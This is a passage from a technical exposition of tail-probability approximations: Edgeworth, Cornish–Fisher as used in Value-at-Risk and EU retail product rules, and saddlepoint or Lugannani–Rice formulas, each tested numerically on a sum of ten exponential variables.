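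|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2×10⁻³ | 5.53×10⁻³ | 4.0×10⁻⁸ | 4.3×10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | −3.0×10⁻⁴ | 5.22×10⁻³ | 2.7×10⁻⁷ | 3.2×10⁻⁷ |
| 6 | −4.8×10⁻⁴ | 4.75×10⁻³ | 1.2×10⁻⁶ | 1.5×10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | 3.5×10⁻⁴ | 5.10×10⁻³ | 3.1×10⁻⁶ | 4.6×10⁻⁶ |
| 8 | −1.0×10⁻⁴ | 4.99×10⁻³ | 4.6×10⁻⁶ | 9.2×10⁻⁶ |
| Exact | | 5.00×10⁻³ | | 7.12×10⁻⁶ |

Above 20, the regrouping improves the estimate. With eight cumulants it is within 0.1% of the true value, while Gram–Charlier with the same eight gives 4.5×10⁻³. Above 30, each group is larger than the one before, and the estimate passes the true value as groups are added. Someone who did not know the true value would have no reason to stop at seven cumulants rather than six or eight.

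### Why the guarantee is no help for rare events

These results are consistent with the theorem, which bounds only the absolute error. The four-cumulant estimate has a smaller absolute error above 30 (7×10⁻⁶) than above 20 (5×10⁻⁴), but an estimate of zero would have had about the same absolute error.

In the tail, the normal approximation can have a small absolute error but a large relative one. *The Practical Scope of the Central Limit Theorem* works out how large a sample must be before skewness stops mattering, and finds that the largest absolute error occurs at z = 0. In the test case, the skewness correction there changes the estimated probability from 0.5 to 0.45795, and the exact value is 0.45793. This correction of 0.042 is more than ten million times larger than the one at z = 6.32, but it changes the estimate by only 8%, whereas the correction at z = 6.32 is 27 times the normal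 approximation.

A uniform bound cannot certify a small probability unless n is enormous. One of the bounds in *Explicit non-asymptotic bounds for the distance to the first-order Edgeworth expansion* (2021) has a leading term of 0.1995K/√n, where K depends on the variables' third absolute moments and is at least 1. n would have to exceed 2×10¹⁸ to bring this term below 1.27×10⁻¹⁰, the normal tail probability at z = 6.32. A bound that shrinks faster with n helps, but it still does not depend on how small the probability is. *Sharp Composition Bounds for Gaussian Differential Privacy via Edgeworth Expansion* (2020), which uses the expansion to calculate how much a series of data releases reveals about one person, warns that the n^(−3/2) rate at which its approximation error shrinks does not extend to error probabilities close to 0 or 1.

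Some bounds tighten away from the mean. *Non-uniform Edgeworth expansions for weakly dependent random variables and their applications* (Hafouta, 2025) divides the uniform bound by (1 + |z|)ᵐ, where m depends on how many cumulants are controlled. The results cover Markov chains, chaotic dynamical systems and other dependent sequences. *Non-uniform bounds and Edgeworth expansions in self-normalized limit theorems* (Beckedorf and Rohde, 2022) has a similar factor for sums divided by the square root of the sum of their squared terms. With m = 4, the factor at z = 6.32 is about 2,900. Between z = 0 and z = 6.32, however, the tail probability falls by a factor of 64,000 for S and about four billion for a normal variable. A larger m makes the bound fall faster, but an exponentially decaying tail probability eventually becomes smaller than any such bound.

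A bound that assumes only finite moments could not do much better. For example, the theorem applies to a sum of n variables with Student's t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which has nine finite cumulants and a smooth density. But far enough out, a single extreme variable can push the sum over the threshold, and the tail probability falls only like z⁻¹⁰. The Edgeworth estimate falls like exp(−z²/2) times a polynomial, so its relative error tends to −100%. The absolute error is then almost the whole tail probability, so it also falls only like z⁻¹⁰.

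Even when the tails are light, the corrections grow with z. The r-th group contains κ₃ʳ multiplied by a polynomial of degree 3r − 1, so it grows like z^(3r−1)/n^(r/2). Its highest power of z is

(φ(z)/z) × (κ₃z³/6)ʳ/r!.

Each such piece is κ₃z³/(6r) times the previous one. Since κ₃ is of order 1/√n, the first few groups stop shrinking once z³ is comparable to √n. In the test case, κ₃z³/6 is 3.3 at threshold 20 and 26.7 at threshold 30. The sum of the pieces over all r is φ(z)/z, which is close to Q(z), times the power series of exp(κ₃z³/6). The Edgeworth expansion replaces this exponential with the first few terms of its power series, which is a poor approximation when the exponent is 26.7.

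The polynomial can also make the estimate negative, as with Gram–Charlier. *Saddlepoint approximations for spatial panel data models* (2020) compares tail approximations for an estimator based on 24 spatial units and finds that the Edgeworth expansion becomes negative in places, with a relative error above 100%.

### Proofs that do control relative error

One can control the relative error by leaving the exponential unexpanded. Fang, Luo and Shao (2019), in *Skewness correction in tail probability approximations for sums of local statistics*, approximate the tail probability by Q(z)exp(κ₃z³/6) and use Stein's method to bound the relative error. Their result does not need Cramér's condition, so it covers discrete variables. It also allows some dependence, since each term of the sum may share a few underlying random variables with others.

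The approximation was tested on the number of pairs of neighbouring successes in 1,500 trials with a success probability of 0.25, simulated a million times. At z = 3, the simulated upper tail probability was 48% above the normal approximation and 21% below the corrected one. At z = 4, it was 2.8 times the normal approximation and 36% below the corrected one. In the lower tail at z = −4, even the corrected probability was about seven times the simulated one, but only one of the million runs fell that low, so this comparison is unreliable.

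Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) add the fourth cumulant in *Refined Cramér-type moderate deviations by Stein's method under dependence*, which makes the factor exp(κ₃z³/6 + (κ₄ − 3κ₃²)z⁴/24). The squared skewness again appears beside κ₄, now in the exponent. Their bound on the relative error holds farther into the tail than the bound of Fang and colleagues.

These results require more than a list of cumulants. The classical version for independent variables assumes that the MGF is finite near 0, and both of the recent papers assume that the terms are bounded, which rules out heavy tails like those of the t-distribution. The standardized threshold z must also grow much more slowly than √n. In the test case, the threshold of 30 corresponds to z = 2√n, which is well outside this range. The skewness factor alone gives 48 for the probability there, and including the fourth cumulant changes it to 2×10⁻¹⁶,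 about 35 billion times too small.

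## The Cornish–Fisher expansion and its record in Value-at-Risk

The Cornish–Fisher expansion rearranges the Edgeworth expansion to give the threshold for a chosen tail probability. E. A. Cornish and R. A. Fisher published it in the late 1930s. Its main users today are in finance, where the standard measure of risk, Value-at-Risk (VaR), is such a threshold. The 99% VaR is the 99th percentile of the loss. Hull, in *VAR versus expected shortfall*, gives the example of a bank whose 10-day 99% VaR is $3 million, which means it has a 1% chance of losing more than that in ten days.

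### Inverting the Edgeworth expansion

Let X have mean 0 and variance 1, and let x be a threshold. Define z as the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with the same probability, so that P(X > x) = Q(z). If X is normal, x and z are equal. Otherwise, write x = z + w₁ + w₂, where w₁ has size 1/√n and w₂ has size 1/n, and put this into the four-cumulant Edgeworth formula:

Q(z) = Q(x) + φ(x) × [κ₃He₂(x)/6 + κ₄He₃(x)/24 + κ₃²He₅(x)/72].

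Now expand the right side around z. The terms of size 1/√n have to cancel, which gives w₁ = κ₃(z² − 1)/6. The terms of size 1/n have to cancel too, so

w₂ = κ₄He₃(z)/24 + κ₃² × [He₅(z) + z(z² − 1)² − 2(z² − 1)(z³ − 3z)]/72.

The fifth powers of z in the square brackets add up to zero, leaving −4z³ + 10z. The result is the Cornish–Fisher formula:

x = z + κ₃(z² − 1)/6 + κ₄(z³ − 3z)/24 − κ₃²(2z³ − 5z)/36.

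To find a VaR, one chooses the probability, looks up z and calculates x. A tail probability requires starting from x, solving the cubic for z and looking up Q(z).

The cancellation continues at higher orders. The r-th Cornish–Fisher group has degree r + 1 in z, compared with 3r − 1 for the Edgeworth group. The size of the r-th Cornish–Fisher group is therefore about z × (z/√n)ʳ, so successive groups shrink as long as z is small compared with √n. For the Edgeworth groups to shrink, z³ must be small compared with √n.

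### The test case

For the sum of ten exponentials, κ₃ = 0.632 and κ₄ = 0.6, and the formula becomes

x = 0.00278z³ + 0.1054z² + 0.9806z − 0.1054.

The threshold 20 corresponds to x = 3.16, which gives z = 2.573 and a tail probability of 5.05×10⁻³, 1% above the exact value. The threshold 30 corresponds to x = 6.32, which gives z = 4.321 and a tail probability of 7.8×10⁻⁶, 9% above the exact value. At this second threshold, the Edgeworth estimate from the same four cumulants is too low by a factor of about 160.

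| Cumulants used | Cornish–Fisher above 20 | Cornish–Fisher above 30 | Edgeworth above 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 7.8×10⁻⁴ | 1.27×10⁻¹⁰ | 1.27×10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | 5.07×10⁻³ | 5.6×10⁻⁶ | 3.5×10⁻⁹ |
| 4 | 5.05×10⁻³ | 7.8×10⁻⁶ | 4.3×10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 4.99×10⁻³ | 7.0×10⁻⁶ | 3.2×10⁻⁷ |
| Exact | 5.00×10⁻³ | 7.12×10⁻⁶ | 7.12×10⁻⁶ |

Even with skewness alone, the estimate above 30 is within 22% of the true value. The terms also shrink as they should, with z = 4.32 giving a normal term of 4.32, a skewness term of 1.86 and a 1/n group of 0.14.

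### Why transforming a normal variable works better

The Edgeworth formula corrects the normal tail at x = 6.32 with a polynomial, while the Cornish–Fisher formula evaluates the normal tail at a different point. Because Q(z) falls roughly like exp(−z²/2), moving that point from 6.32 to 4.32 raises the probability about 60,000-fold. The exact answer corresponds to z = 4.340, so the formula's z is off by 0.019. The relative error in the probability is about z times the error in z, here 9%, so a small error in z has a small effect at least until z becomes large.

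Theory gives this limited support. *Rearranging Edgeworth-Cornish-Fisher Expansions* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2007) states the standard result for sample averages. With four cumulants, the error in the quantile x is at most a constant times n^(−3/2) for all probabilities between some εₙ and 1 − εₙ. The cutoff εₙ may shrink like a power of 1/n, so the result covers moderately rare events but not exponentially rare ones. *Non-asymptotic results for Cornish-Fisher expansions* (2016) replaces the unknown constant with a computable bound whenever such a bound exists for the Edgeworth expansion.

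The test case is also favorable to the Cornish–Fisher formula, which fits few other distributions so well. The sum of ten exponentials has a gamma distribution, and Wilson and Hilferty found in 1931 that the cube root of a gamma variable is very nearly normal. A gamma variable is therefore very nearly the cube of a normal variable, and the Cornish–Fisher formula produces a cubic polynomial in a normal variable.

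Even here, the fit fails far into the tail. *The Cornish-Fisher-Expansion in the Context of Delta-Gamma-Normal Approximations* (Jaschke, 2001) shows that the density of a polynomial in a normal variable, with degree d and leading coefficient c, falls roughly like exp(−(x/c)^(2/d)/2). For a quadratic this is an exponential tail, which is why the skewness alone did so well. For a cubic the exponent grows only like x^(2/3), so the density falls more slowly than an exponential and the formula must eventually overestimate. In the test case, the four-cumulant estimate of the probability of exceeding 60 is 7.9×10⁻¹⁶, and the exact probability is 2.9×10⁻¹⁶. If X has a power-law tail, the formula eventually underestimates, because exp(−x^(2/3)) falls faster than any power of x.

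### Where the formula stops increasing

A larger z means a smaller tail probability, so x should rise with z. A cubic does not always do this. The derivative of x is a quadratic in z:

(κ₄/8 − κ₃²/6)z² + (κ₃/3)z + (1 − κ₄/8 + 5κ₃²/36).

It is positive everywhere if the coefficient of z² is positive and the quadratic has no real roots, that is, if

κ₃²/9 < 4 × (κ₄/8 − κ₃²/6) × (1 − κ₄/8 + 5κ₃²/36).

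With no skewness, this allows an excess kurtosis between 0 and 8. The absolute skewness cannot exceed 6(√2 − 1) ≈ 2.49. Both upper limits are at least twice those of the four-cumulant Gram–Charlier density.

The test case is just outside the allowed region, because its skewness is 0.632 and the largest allowed at an excess kurtosis of 0.6 is 0.620. The derivative is negative for z between about −19 and −6, which doesn't affect the upper tail but makes the far lower tail wrong. As z decreases, the curve stops falling at x = −2.8, which corresponds to a sum of 1.16. The transformed normal variable therefore practically never falls below 1.16, while the real sum does so with probability 4×10⁻⁷.

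For a sum of n independent terms, with n large, the condition reduces to κ₄ > 14κ₃²/9. Both sides shrink like 1/n, so adding terms does not break the condition, whereas it does break the corresponding condition for a skewed Gram–Charlier density. Sums of exponentials always have κ₄ = 1.5κ₃², slightly below the required 1.56κ₃², so they fail at every n. However, the interval where the approximate quantile decreases runs from about z = −6√n to −2√n, which moves farther into the tail as n grows.

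Financial returns can violate the condition in the middle of the distribution. At z = 0 the derivative is 1 − κ₄/8 + 5κ₃²/36, which is negative when the excess kurtosis exceeds 8 + 10κ₃²/9. Portfolio Optimizer's *Corrected Cornish-Fisher Expansion*, a software vendor's article, fits the formula to daily returns from 1993 to 2023 of a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The resulting quantiles between 20% and 40% are positive and those between 60% and 80% are negative, so they are in the wrong order.

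Chernozhukov and colleagues propose a simple repair called rearrangement. They calculate x on a fine, even grid of probabilities and sort the values into increasing order. They prove that sorting never increases the average error over the range of probabilities, whatever power of the error is averaged, and that for powers above 1 it strictly reduces the error if the original curve falls anywhere. They prove this by swapping two values at a time. If the true curve rises, swapping a pair that is in the wrong order can't increase the pair's total error.

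Chernozhukov and colleagues tested sorting on averages of n very skewed gamma variables, with a shape parameter of 1/16. Sorting cut the largest quantile error from 1.53 to 0.49 standard deviations at n = 4, and from 0.24 to 0.10 at n = 16. At n = 32 it made no visible difference, because the curve was already increasing over the range tested. The guarantee applies to the range as a whole, however, and they note that a particular quantile can get worse. Sorting only reorders the values the formula has produced, so in the test case it does not restore the missing probability below 1.16.

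### The skewness and kurtosis that come out

If you put a skewness and an excess kurtosis into the formula and apply it to a standard normal variable, the result generally has a different skewness and excess kurtosis. Maillard's *A User’s Guide to the Cornish Fisher Expansion* names this confusion as one of two pitfalls, the other being to leave the region where the formula is valid. The variance changes as well. Instead of 1, it is

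1 + κ₄²/96 + 25κ₃⁴/1296 − κ₄κ₃²/36.

The discrepancy arises because the formula matches the cumulants only up to terms of size 1/n. The discrepancy is small near the normal distribution. In the test case, the skewness comes out as 0.638 instead of 0.632, and the excess kurtosis as 0.611 instead of 0.6. But an input skewness of 0 and excess kurtosis of 3 produce an excess kurtosis of 8.1.

The remedy is to look for inputs that produce the right outputs and then divide by the new standard deviation. For an excess kurtosis of 3, the right input is about 1.65. The Laplace distribution (a two-sided exponential) and Student's t-distribution with six degrees of freedom both have no skewness and an excess kurtosis of 3, so they can serve as a check:

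| Tail probability | Uncorrected formula | Corrected formula | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.03 | 2.68 | 2.77 | 2.57 |
| 0.1% | 5.62 | 4.42 | 4.39 | 4.25 |

The thresholds are in standard deviations. The uncorrected formula gives thresholds that are too high for both distributions, by more than one standard deviation at 0.1%. In the test case, the correction reduces the overestimate above 30 from 9% to 4%.

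Finding the right inputs requires solving two simultaneous high-degree equations. In *Computation of the Corrected Cornish–Fisher Expansion using the Response Surface Methodology*, Amédée-Manesme, Barthélémy and Maillard (2017) consider this too slow for everyday use and fit polynomials that give the inputs directly. They recommend combining this correction with Chernozhukov and colleagues' rearrangement.

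### Option portfolios

Banks began to use the expansion for portfolios containing options. An option's value is a curved function of the price of the underlying asset, so its gains and losses are skewed even if the price changes are normal. In the 1990s RiskMetrics, the risk system developed at J. P. Morgan, popularised a quadratic model of this curvature:

V = θ + Δ·X + ½X·ΓX.

V is the change in the portfolio's value, and X is a list of normally distributed changes in prices and interest rates with covariance matrix Σ. Δ and Γ, called delta and gamma, hold the first and second derivatives of the portfolio's value. The cumulants of V have exact formulas. For r ≥ 2,

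κᵣ = ½(r − 1)! × tr((ΓΣ)ʳ) + ½r! × Δ·Σ(ΓΣ)^(r−2)Δ,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The only sampling noise in these cumulants comes from Σ.

Mina and Ulmer's *Delta-Gamma Four Ways* (MSCI, 1999) compares four ways of getting VaR from this model: the Cornish–Fisher expansion, Johnson transformations (another way of matching four moments), numerical inversion of the characteristic function, and simulation of the quadratic model. Jaschke reports that Mina and Ulmer found the Cornish–Fisher expansion "extremely fast" but its results "unacceptable" for one of their four sample portfolios. Pichler and Selitsch, whom Jaschke also cites, compared five methods and recommended the Cornish–Fisher expansion with six moments.

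Jaschke's own tests show that the method is safe when the distribution is nearly normal. He used two real portfolios of Bankgesellschaft Berlin, each on two dates, from a system with 928 risk factors. The four-cumulant formula reproduced the 99% VaR to within about 2×10⁻⁶ standard deviations. The skewness of these portfolios was below 0.1 and their excess kurtosis about 0.01, and even the plain normal value of 2.33 was within 0.09 standard deviations of the right answer.

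A single trading desk may depend on only one or two risk factors, so Jaschke also looked at the worst cases. The most extreme portfolio with one risk factor is purely quadratic. Selling options and hedging away the linear part leaves a loss proportional to Z² − 1, where Z is standard normal. The true 99% VaR is then 3.98 standard deviations, while the normal approximation gives 2.33 and the four-cumulant formula gives 4.20. For the opposite position, which buys the options, the true VaR is 0.71, but the formula gives 0.04. The skewness of 2.83 is outside the valid region, and the formula's curve is falling at the 99% level. Rearrangement, which sorts the formula's values, raises the answer to 0.69, very close to the true VaR.

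Adding cumulants does not reliably improve the approximation for such portfolios. Jaschke finds that expansions up to the eighth or sixteenth cumulant are more accurate near the normal distribution and less reliable far from it. He also proves that for this quadratic model the underlying Edgeworth series converges only if V is exactly normal.

Still, he calls the method "probably underrated", because the other errors in a VaR calculation are often larger. Estimating Σ from 250 trading days produces an error of about 0.1 standard deviations in the 99% VaR of a normal portfolio without options, and about 0.3 in one of his examples with curvature. The quadratic model itself can produce much larger errors. A bank that sells digital options pays a fixed sum if a price falls below some level. If the chance of this is just over 1%, the 99% VaR can reach 9.95 standard deviations, almost the largest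 value possible for any distribution.

The Cornish–Fisher formula would fail in this calculation even with the exact cumulants, because it treats the loss as a low-degree polynomial in a normal variable, and a rare, sudden loss is nothing like one. The loss has a skewness of about 9.8 and an excess kurtosis of about 95, from which the formula gives a 99% "loss" of −4.7 standard deviations, which is a gain. Sorting the formula's quantiles into increasing order changes the answer to 19 standard deviations, which is impossible for any distribution.

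### Estimating the inputs from returns

Fund managers often have no model of the portfolio, so they estimate the skewness and kurtosis from past returns. Analysts call the resulting Cornish–Fisher estimate modified VaR. *Estimation and decomposition of downside risk for portfolios with non-normal returns* describes it as fast to compute and reliable for non-normal returns, and extends it to expected shortfall, the average loss when the VaR is exceeded. Amédée-Manesme and colleagues point out that modified VaR needs less data than reading a percentile off the sample. For example, EU insurance rules use a 0.5% tail, which is expected to contain one observation in 200. Collecting 200 monthly returns takes about 17 years.

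Martin and Arora find in *Inefficiency and bias of modified value-at-risk and expected shortfall* that the skewness and kurtosis corrections can reduce bias but inflate the standard error. Arora's thesis, *Variability in Modified Estimators of VaR and ES*, describes the standard errors as potentially "highly inflated".

A calculation for exactly normal returns shows the mechanism. The formula multiplies the standard error of the sample skewness, √(6/N), by (z² − 1)/6 and that of the excess kurtosis, √(24/N), by (z³ − 3z)/24. Both factors grow quickly in the tail. For 250 daily returns, the standard errors of the estimated thresholds, in standard deviations of the return, are:

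| Tail probability | From mean and variance only | With skewness and kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 0.1% | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| One in a million | 0.22 | 1.34 |

At 1%, the extra noise may be worth accepting if the returns are clearly skewed. At one in a million, the true threshold is 4.75 and the standard error is 1.34, which makes the estimate almost useless. Real returns have heavier tails, which make it even noisier.

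### The EU's rules for retail investment products

The formula is also part of European law. Anyone who sells a packaged investment product to retail customers in the EU has to provide a short document that rates its risk from 1 to 7. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/653* (2017) prescribes how to calculate the rating. For products whose value moves in proportion to the underlying investments, which includes many ordinary funds, the market-risk part starts from a 97.5% VaR, calculated from the moments of up to five years of returns:

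VaR = σ√N × (−1.96 + 0.474μ₁/√N − 0.0687μ₂/N + 0.146μ₁²/N) − 0.5σ²N.

Here σ, μ₁ and μ₂ are the volatility, skewness and excess kurtosis of the return over one trading period, and N is the number of periods in the recommended holding period. The coefficients come from the Cornish–Fisher formula at z = −1.96. The divisions by √N and N come from summing N independent returns. A second formula converts the VaR into the annual volatility that would produce the same VaR if returns were normal, and this volatility determines the market-risk class. In the FCA's *Annex II Methodology for the presentation of risk* (2017), the UK regulator's copy of the rules, class 4 covers volatilities from 12% to 20% and class 5 covers those from 20% to 30%.

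The corrections nearly vanish over long holding periods. Suppose a fund has a recommended holding period of five years, or about 1,260 trading days, and its daily returns have a skewness of −1 and an excess kurtosis of 20. The bracket is then −1.974 instead of −1.96, a difference of 0.7%. This would change the risk class only if the fund were already very close to a boundary. For a holding period of one day the bracket would be −3.66, but an excess kurtosis of 20 is far outside the region where the formula is valid.

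The regulation requires neither the corrected inputs that Maillard recommends nor a check that the formula is increasing. At long holding periods neither omission matters much, because a sum of 1,260 independent returns is close to normal and a 2.5% tail is not extreme. Amendments up to 2022 left the VaR formula as it was in 2017. The regulation remains in force in the EU, but the UK has revoked its version.

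## Saddlepoint approximations and the Lugannani–Rice formula

The Gram–Charlier, Edgeworth and Cornish–Fisher formulas use the CGF only at t = 0, where its derivatives are the cumulants. A saddlepoint approximation uses the CGF at a different t, which depends on the threshold. It therefore needs the whole function K(t), which four cumulants do not determine. For many quantities, K(t) is available. For example, the CGF of a sum of independent terms with known distributions is the sum of their CGFs.

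*Saddlepoint Approximations in Statistics* (Daniels, 1954) applied the method to the density of a sample mean. *Saddle Point Approximation for the Distribution of the Sum* (Lugannani and Rice, 1980) derived the now widely used formula for tail probabilities.

### Exponential tilting

Let X have density p and CGF K. Exponential tilting multiplies p(y) by exp(ty), which for positive t gives more weight to large values, and then divides by the MGF so that the total probability is still 1:

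pₜ(y) = exp(ty − K(t)) × p(y).

The tilted distribution has the CGF K(s + t) − K(t), as a function of s. Its mean is therefore K′(t) and its variance is K″(t). Because the variance is positive, K′(t) rises with t, so at most one t satisfies

K′(t) = x.

This t is the saddlepoint for the threshold x, and tilting by it makes the mean equal to x. It is called a saddlepoint because, in the complex plane, the absolute value of exp(K(s) − sx) has a minimum at s = t along the real line and a maximum there along the vertical line through t.

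In the test case, tilting an exponential variable with mean 1 gives an exponential variable with mean 1/(1 − t). The saddlepoint for the threshold 30 is t = 2/3, which triples the mean of each of the ten variables. The tilted sum has mean 30 and variance 90. It exceeds 30 about 46% of the time, compared with about once in 140,000 draws for the original sum.

The textbook chapter *Saddlepoint Approximations for the Mean* gives two reasons for choosing the exponential tilt over other reweightings that move the mean to x. The tilted density is closer to p than any other density with mean x in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The tilt is also easy to undo for a sum, because the product of the factors exp(tyᵢ) depends only on the total.

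### Daniels's density formula

Rearranging the definition of the tilted density at y = x gives an exact identity:

p(x) = exp(K(t) − tx) × pₜ(x).

The only unknown on the right is pₜ(x), the tilted density at its own mean. A normal approximation is at its best there, and gives 1/√(2πK″(t)). The result is Daniels's formula:

p(x) ≈ exp(K(t) − tx) / √(2πK″(t)).

It is more accurate than a normal approximation usually is, because the leading error vanishes at the mean. The Edgeworth correction for skewness is proportional to He₃, and He₃(0) = 0. The next group of Edgeworth terms does not vanish, and it multiplies the formula by

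1 + λ₄/8 − 5λ₃²/24,

where λ₃ and λ₄ are the skewness and excess kurtosis of the tilted distribution. Both λ₄ and λ₃² have size 1/n for a sum of n terms, so the relative error of Daniels's formula has size 1/n. The textbook chapter compares the method to using a low-order Taylor expansion at many points, where the Edgeworth expansion uses one high-order expansion at a single point.

For the sum S of ten exponentials, the formula gives the exact density x⁹exp(−x)/9!, except that it replaces 9! = 362,880 with Stirling's approximation, 359,870. The estimate is therefore 0.84% too high at every x, even far into the tail. Multiplying by the correction factor, 1 + 0.6/8 − 5 × 0.4/24 = 0.9917, removes almost all of this error, and rescaling the approximate density to integrate to 1 removes all of it.

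The test case is favourable here too. Daniels proved that the formula is exact, or exact after rescaling, only for the normal, gamma and inverse normal families. Another check, from the textbook chapter, uses the mean of five variables uniform between −1 and 1. The largest relative error in the density is 1.65%, near the end of the range, where the density is less than a ten-thousandth of its peak.

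### From the density to the tail

Undoing the tilt for a whole tail gives another exact identity:

P(X > x) = exp(K(t) − tx) × E[exp(−t(Y − x)); Y > x],

where Y has the tilted distribution and the average counts only values of Y above x. For a threshold above the mean, t is positive, so the quantity being averaged is at most 1. Replacing the whole average by 1 gives the Chernoff bound, exp(K(t) − tx), which the tail probability can never exceed.

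Treating Y as normal with mean x and variance K″(t) gives an estimate instead of a bound:

P(X > x) ≈ exp(K(t) − tx) × exp(u²/2) × Q(u), with u = t√K″(t).

In *Notes on the saddlepoint expansion*, Durisi and Lancho add a correction for the skewness of the tilted distribution. They test the result on a sum of 100 gamma variables, for tail probabilities down to about 10⁻⁸. The normal approximation is accurate only near the mean, and the Chernoff bound has the right slope but is too high. Their corrected estimate is accurate over the whole range.

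The Lugannani–Rice formula usually does better still. Kato, Sekine and Yoshikawa (2013), in *Order Estimates for the Exact Lugannani–Rice Expansion*, derive it from an exact integral over complex values of s:

P(X > x) = (1/2πi) ∫ exp(K(s) − sx) ds/s.

Here s runs up a vertical line to the right of 0, and we can choose the line through the saddlepoint t. The factor 1/s is infinite at s = 0. If the threshold is close to the mean, t is close to 0, and 1/s varies too quickly near t for a simple approximation.

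The remedy is to change variables so that the exponent becomes exactly quadratic, as it would be for a normal distribution. Define v by

v²/2 − wv = K(s) − sx,

with w chosen so that s = t corresponds to v = w. Putting both values into the equation gives w²/2 = tx − K(t). The factor ds/s becomes g(v)dv, where g(v) = s′(v)/s(v).

Now split g(v) into 1/v and a remainder. The integral with 1/v is exactly Q(w). The remainder is finite at v = 0 and varies slowly, so replace it by its value at the saddlepoint, g(w) − 1/w. Differentiating the definition of v twice at that point gives K″(t)s′(w)² = 1, which makes g(w) equal to 1/u. The integral that is left is φ(w), and the sum of the two parts is the Lugannani–Rice formula:

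P(X > x) ≈ Q(w) + φ(w) × (1/u − 1/w),

w = sign(t) × √(2(tx − K(t))), u = t√K″(t).

For a normal variable, w and u both equal the standardised threshold z, and the formula reduces to Q(z). For other variables, Q(w) is the normal tail probability at a shifted threshold, much as in the Cornish–Fisher method, and the second term corrects that probability.

### The test case

For S, K(t) = −10 ln(1 − t), K′(t) = 10/(1 − t) and K″(t) = 10/(1 − t)². For the threshold 30, the calculation goes as follows:

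- Setting K′(t) = 30 gives t = 2/3.
- K(2/3) = 10 ln 3 = 10.986, and K″(2/3) = 90.
- w = √(2 × (20 − 10.986)) = 4.246, and u = (2/3) × √90 = 6.325.
- Q(w) = 1.089×10⁻⁵, φ(w) = 4.86×10⁻⁵, and 1/u − 1/w = −0.0774.
- The estimate is 1.089×10⁻⁵ − 0.376×10⁻⁵ = 7.13×10⁻⁶.

The exact value is 7.12×10⁻⁶, so the estimate is off by less than 0.1%. For a threshold of 20, the values t = 1/2, w = 2.477 and u = 3.162 give an estimate of 4.997×10⁻³, compared with an exact value of 4.995×10⁻³.

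| Method | Above 20 | Above 30 | Relative error above 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernoff bound | 4.6×10⁻² | 1.2×10⁻⁴ | 17 times too high |
| Tilted normal | 5.40×10⁻³ | 7.50×10⁻⁶ | +5.3% |
| Tilted normal with skewness | 4.994×10⁻³ | 7.155×10⁻⁶ | +0.5% |
| Lugannani–Rice | 4.997×10⁻³ | 7.127×10⁻⁶ | +0.07% |
| Lugannani–Rice with one more term | 4.995×10⁻³ | 7.121×10⁻⁶ | −0.004% |
| Exact | 4.995×10⁻³ | 7.122×10⁻⁶ | |

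The extra term in the fifth row comes from the next step of Kato and colleagues' expansion, and it uses the third and fourth derivatives of K at the saddlepoint.

The Lugannani–Rice formula loses little accuracy farther into the tail. Its basic form overestimates the probability of exceeding 60 by only 0.16%, whereas the four-cumulant Cornish–Fisher estimate was almost three times too high. As the threshold goes to infinity, the formula's error tends to 0.84%, the same as that of Daniels's density.

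### Relative error in theory and practice

Daniels's main theorem is that, under general conditions, the relative error of the density formula is of order 1/n, uniformly over all possible values of the sample mean. The Edgeworth theorem, by contrast, bounds only the absolute error. A uniform bound on a density's relative error also applies to tail probabilities, because if the density is off by at most 1% everywhere, its tail integrals are too.

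Lugannani and Rice avoid integrating the density and conjecture that their formula's error is of the same order as the integrated density's. They prove that their series is asymptotic when the threshold for the sample mean is fixed, so z grows like √n. The Edgeworth expansion breaks down at such thresholds. For fixed z, Kato and colleagues show under some further conditions that the basic formula has error of order n^(−3/2), and that one more term reduces it to order n^(−5/2).

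The uniformity in Daniels's theorem depends on the shape of the tilted distribution. For S, tilting changes the scale but not the shape, so λ₃ and λ₄ are the same at every threshold. If tilting makes a distribution more skewed or splits it into separate peaks, the normal approximation gets worse as the threshold moves.

The Lugannani–Rice series also need not converge. Lugannani and Rice calculate the probability that the sum of four variables, each uniform between −1 and 1, exceeds 3.2. The exact probability is 1.067×10⁻³. The smallest term of the series has magnitude 2.8×10⁻⁶, but stopping there leaves an error of 4.9×10⁻⁶, partly because the series omits a small piece of the integral. The relative error is still only about 0.5%.

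The theorems cover large n, but people often apply the formula to a single variable. Kato and colleagues describe this as common in finance and surprisingly successful given the lack of theoretical justification. The textbook chapter reports how the formula does in several cases:

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of five uniform variables | Errors of at most about 2.5%; 0.7% at a probability of 8×10⁻⁶ |
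| One uniform variable | Errors up to about 10% |
| Sum of a random number of exponentials, four on average | Errors below 0.5%, down to a probability of 9×10⁻⁴ |
| One variable with density exp(x − exp(x)) | An estimate of 2.4×10⁻⁶ where the exact value is 5.1×10⁻⁶ |
| One variable with a density that has several peaks | Errors up to 30% |

The Edgeworth approximation's error can reach 20% for the mean of five uniform variables. Results for single variables vary because the saddlepoint approximation's accuracy depends on how close the tilted distribution is to normal, as the textbook chapter explains. Summing many terms is one way, but not the only way, to bring that distribution close to normal.

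### Thresholds near the mean

At the mean itself, t, w and u are all zero, and 1/u − 1/w is the difference of two infinite quantities. The formula nevertheless has a finite limit:

P(X > mean) ≈ 1/2 − κ₃/(6√(2π)),

where κ₃ is the skewness. Lugannani and Rice point out that this agrees with the Edgeworth series.

Very close to the mean, the Lugannani–Rice formula subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers, so rounding errors can ruin the result. *Saddlepoint approximation for the distribution function near the mean* (Yang and Kolassa, 2002) proposes a fix. A cruder fix is to switch to the normal approximation, as *Optimization of Sparse VLSF Codes for Short-Packet Transmission via Saddlepoint Methods* (Sun, Perlaza and colleagues, 2026) does within about 0.1 standard deviations of the mean. The switch creates a small jump in the estimated curve but does not affect estimates for rare events.

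### Variables on a lattice

If X takes only whole-number values, the formula needs a correction, just as the Edgeworth expansion does. To estimate P(X ≥ k), solve K′(t) = k and replace u with

u = (1 − exp(−t)) × √K″(t).

The integral over a tail becomes a sum over whole numbers, and the factor 1 − exp(−t) comes from adding up a geometric series.

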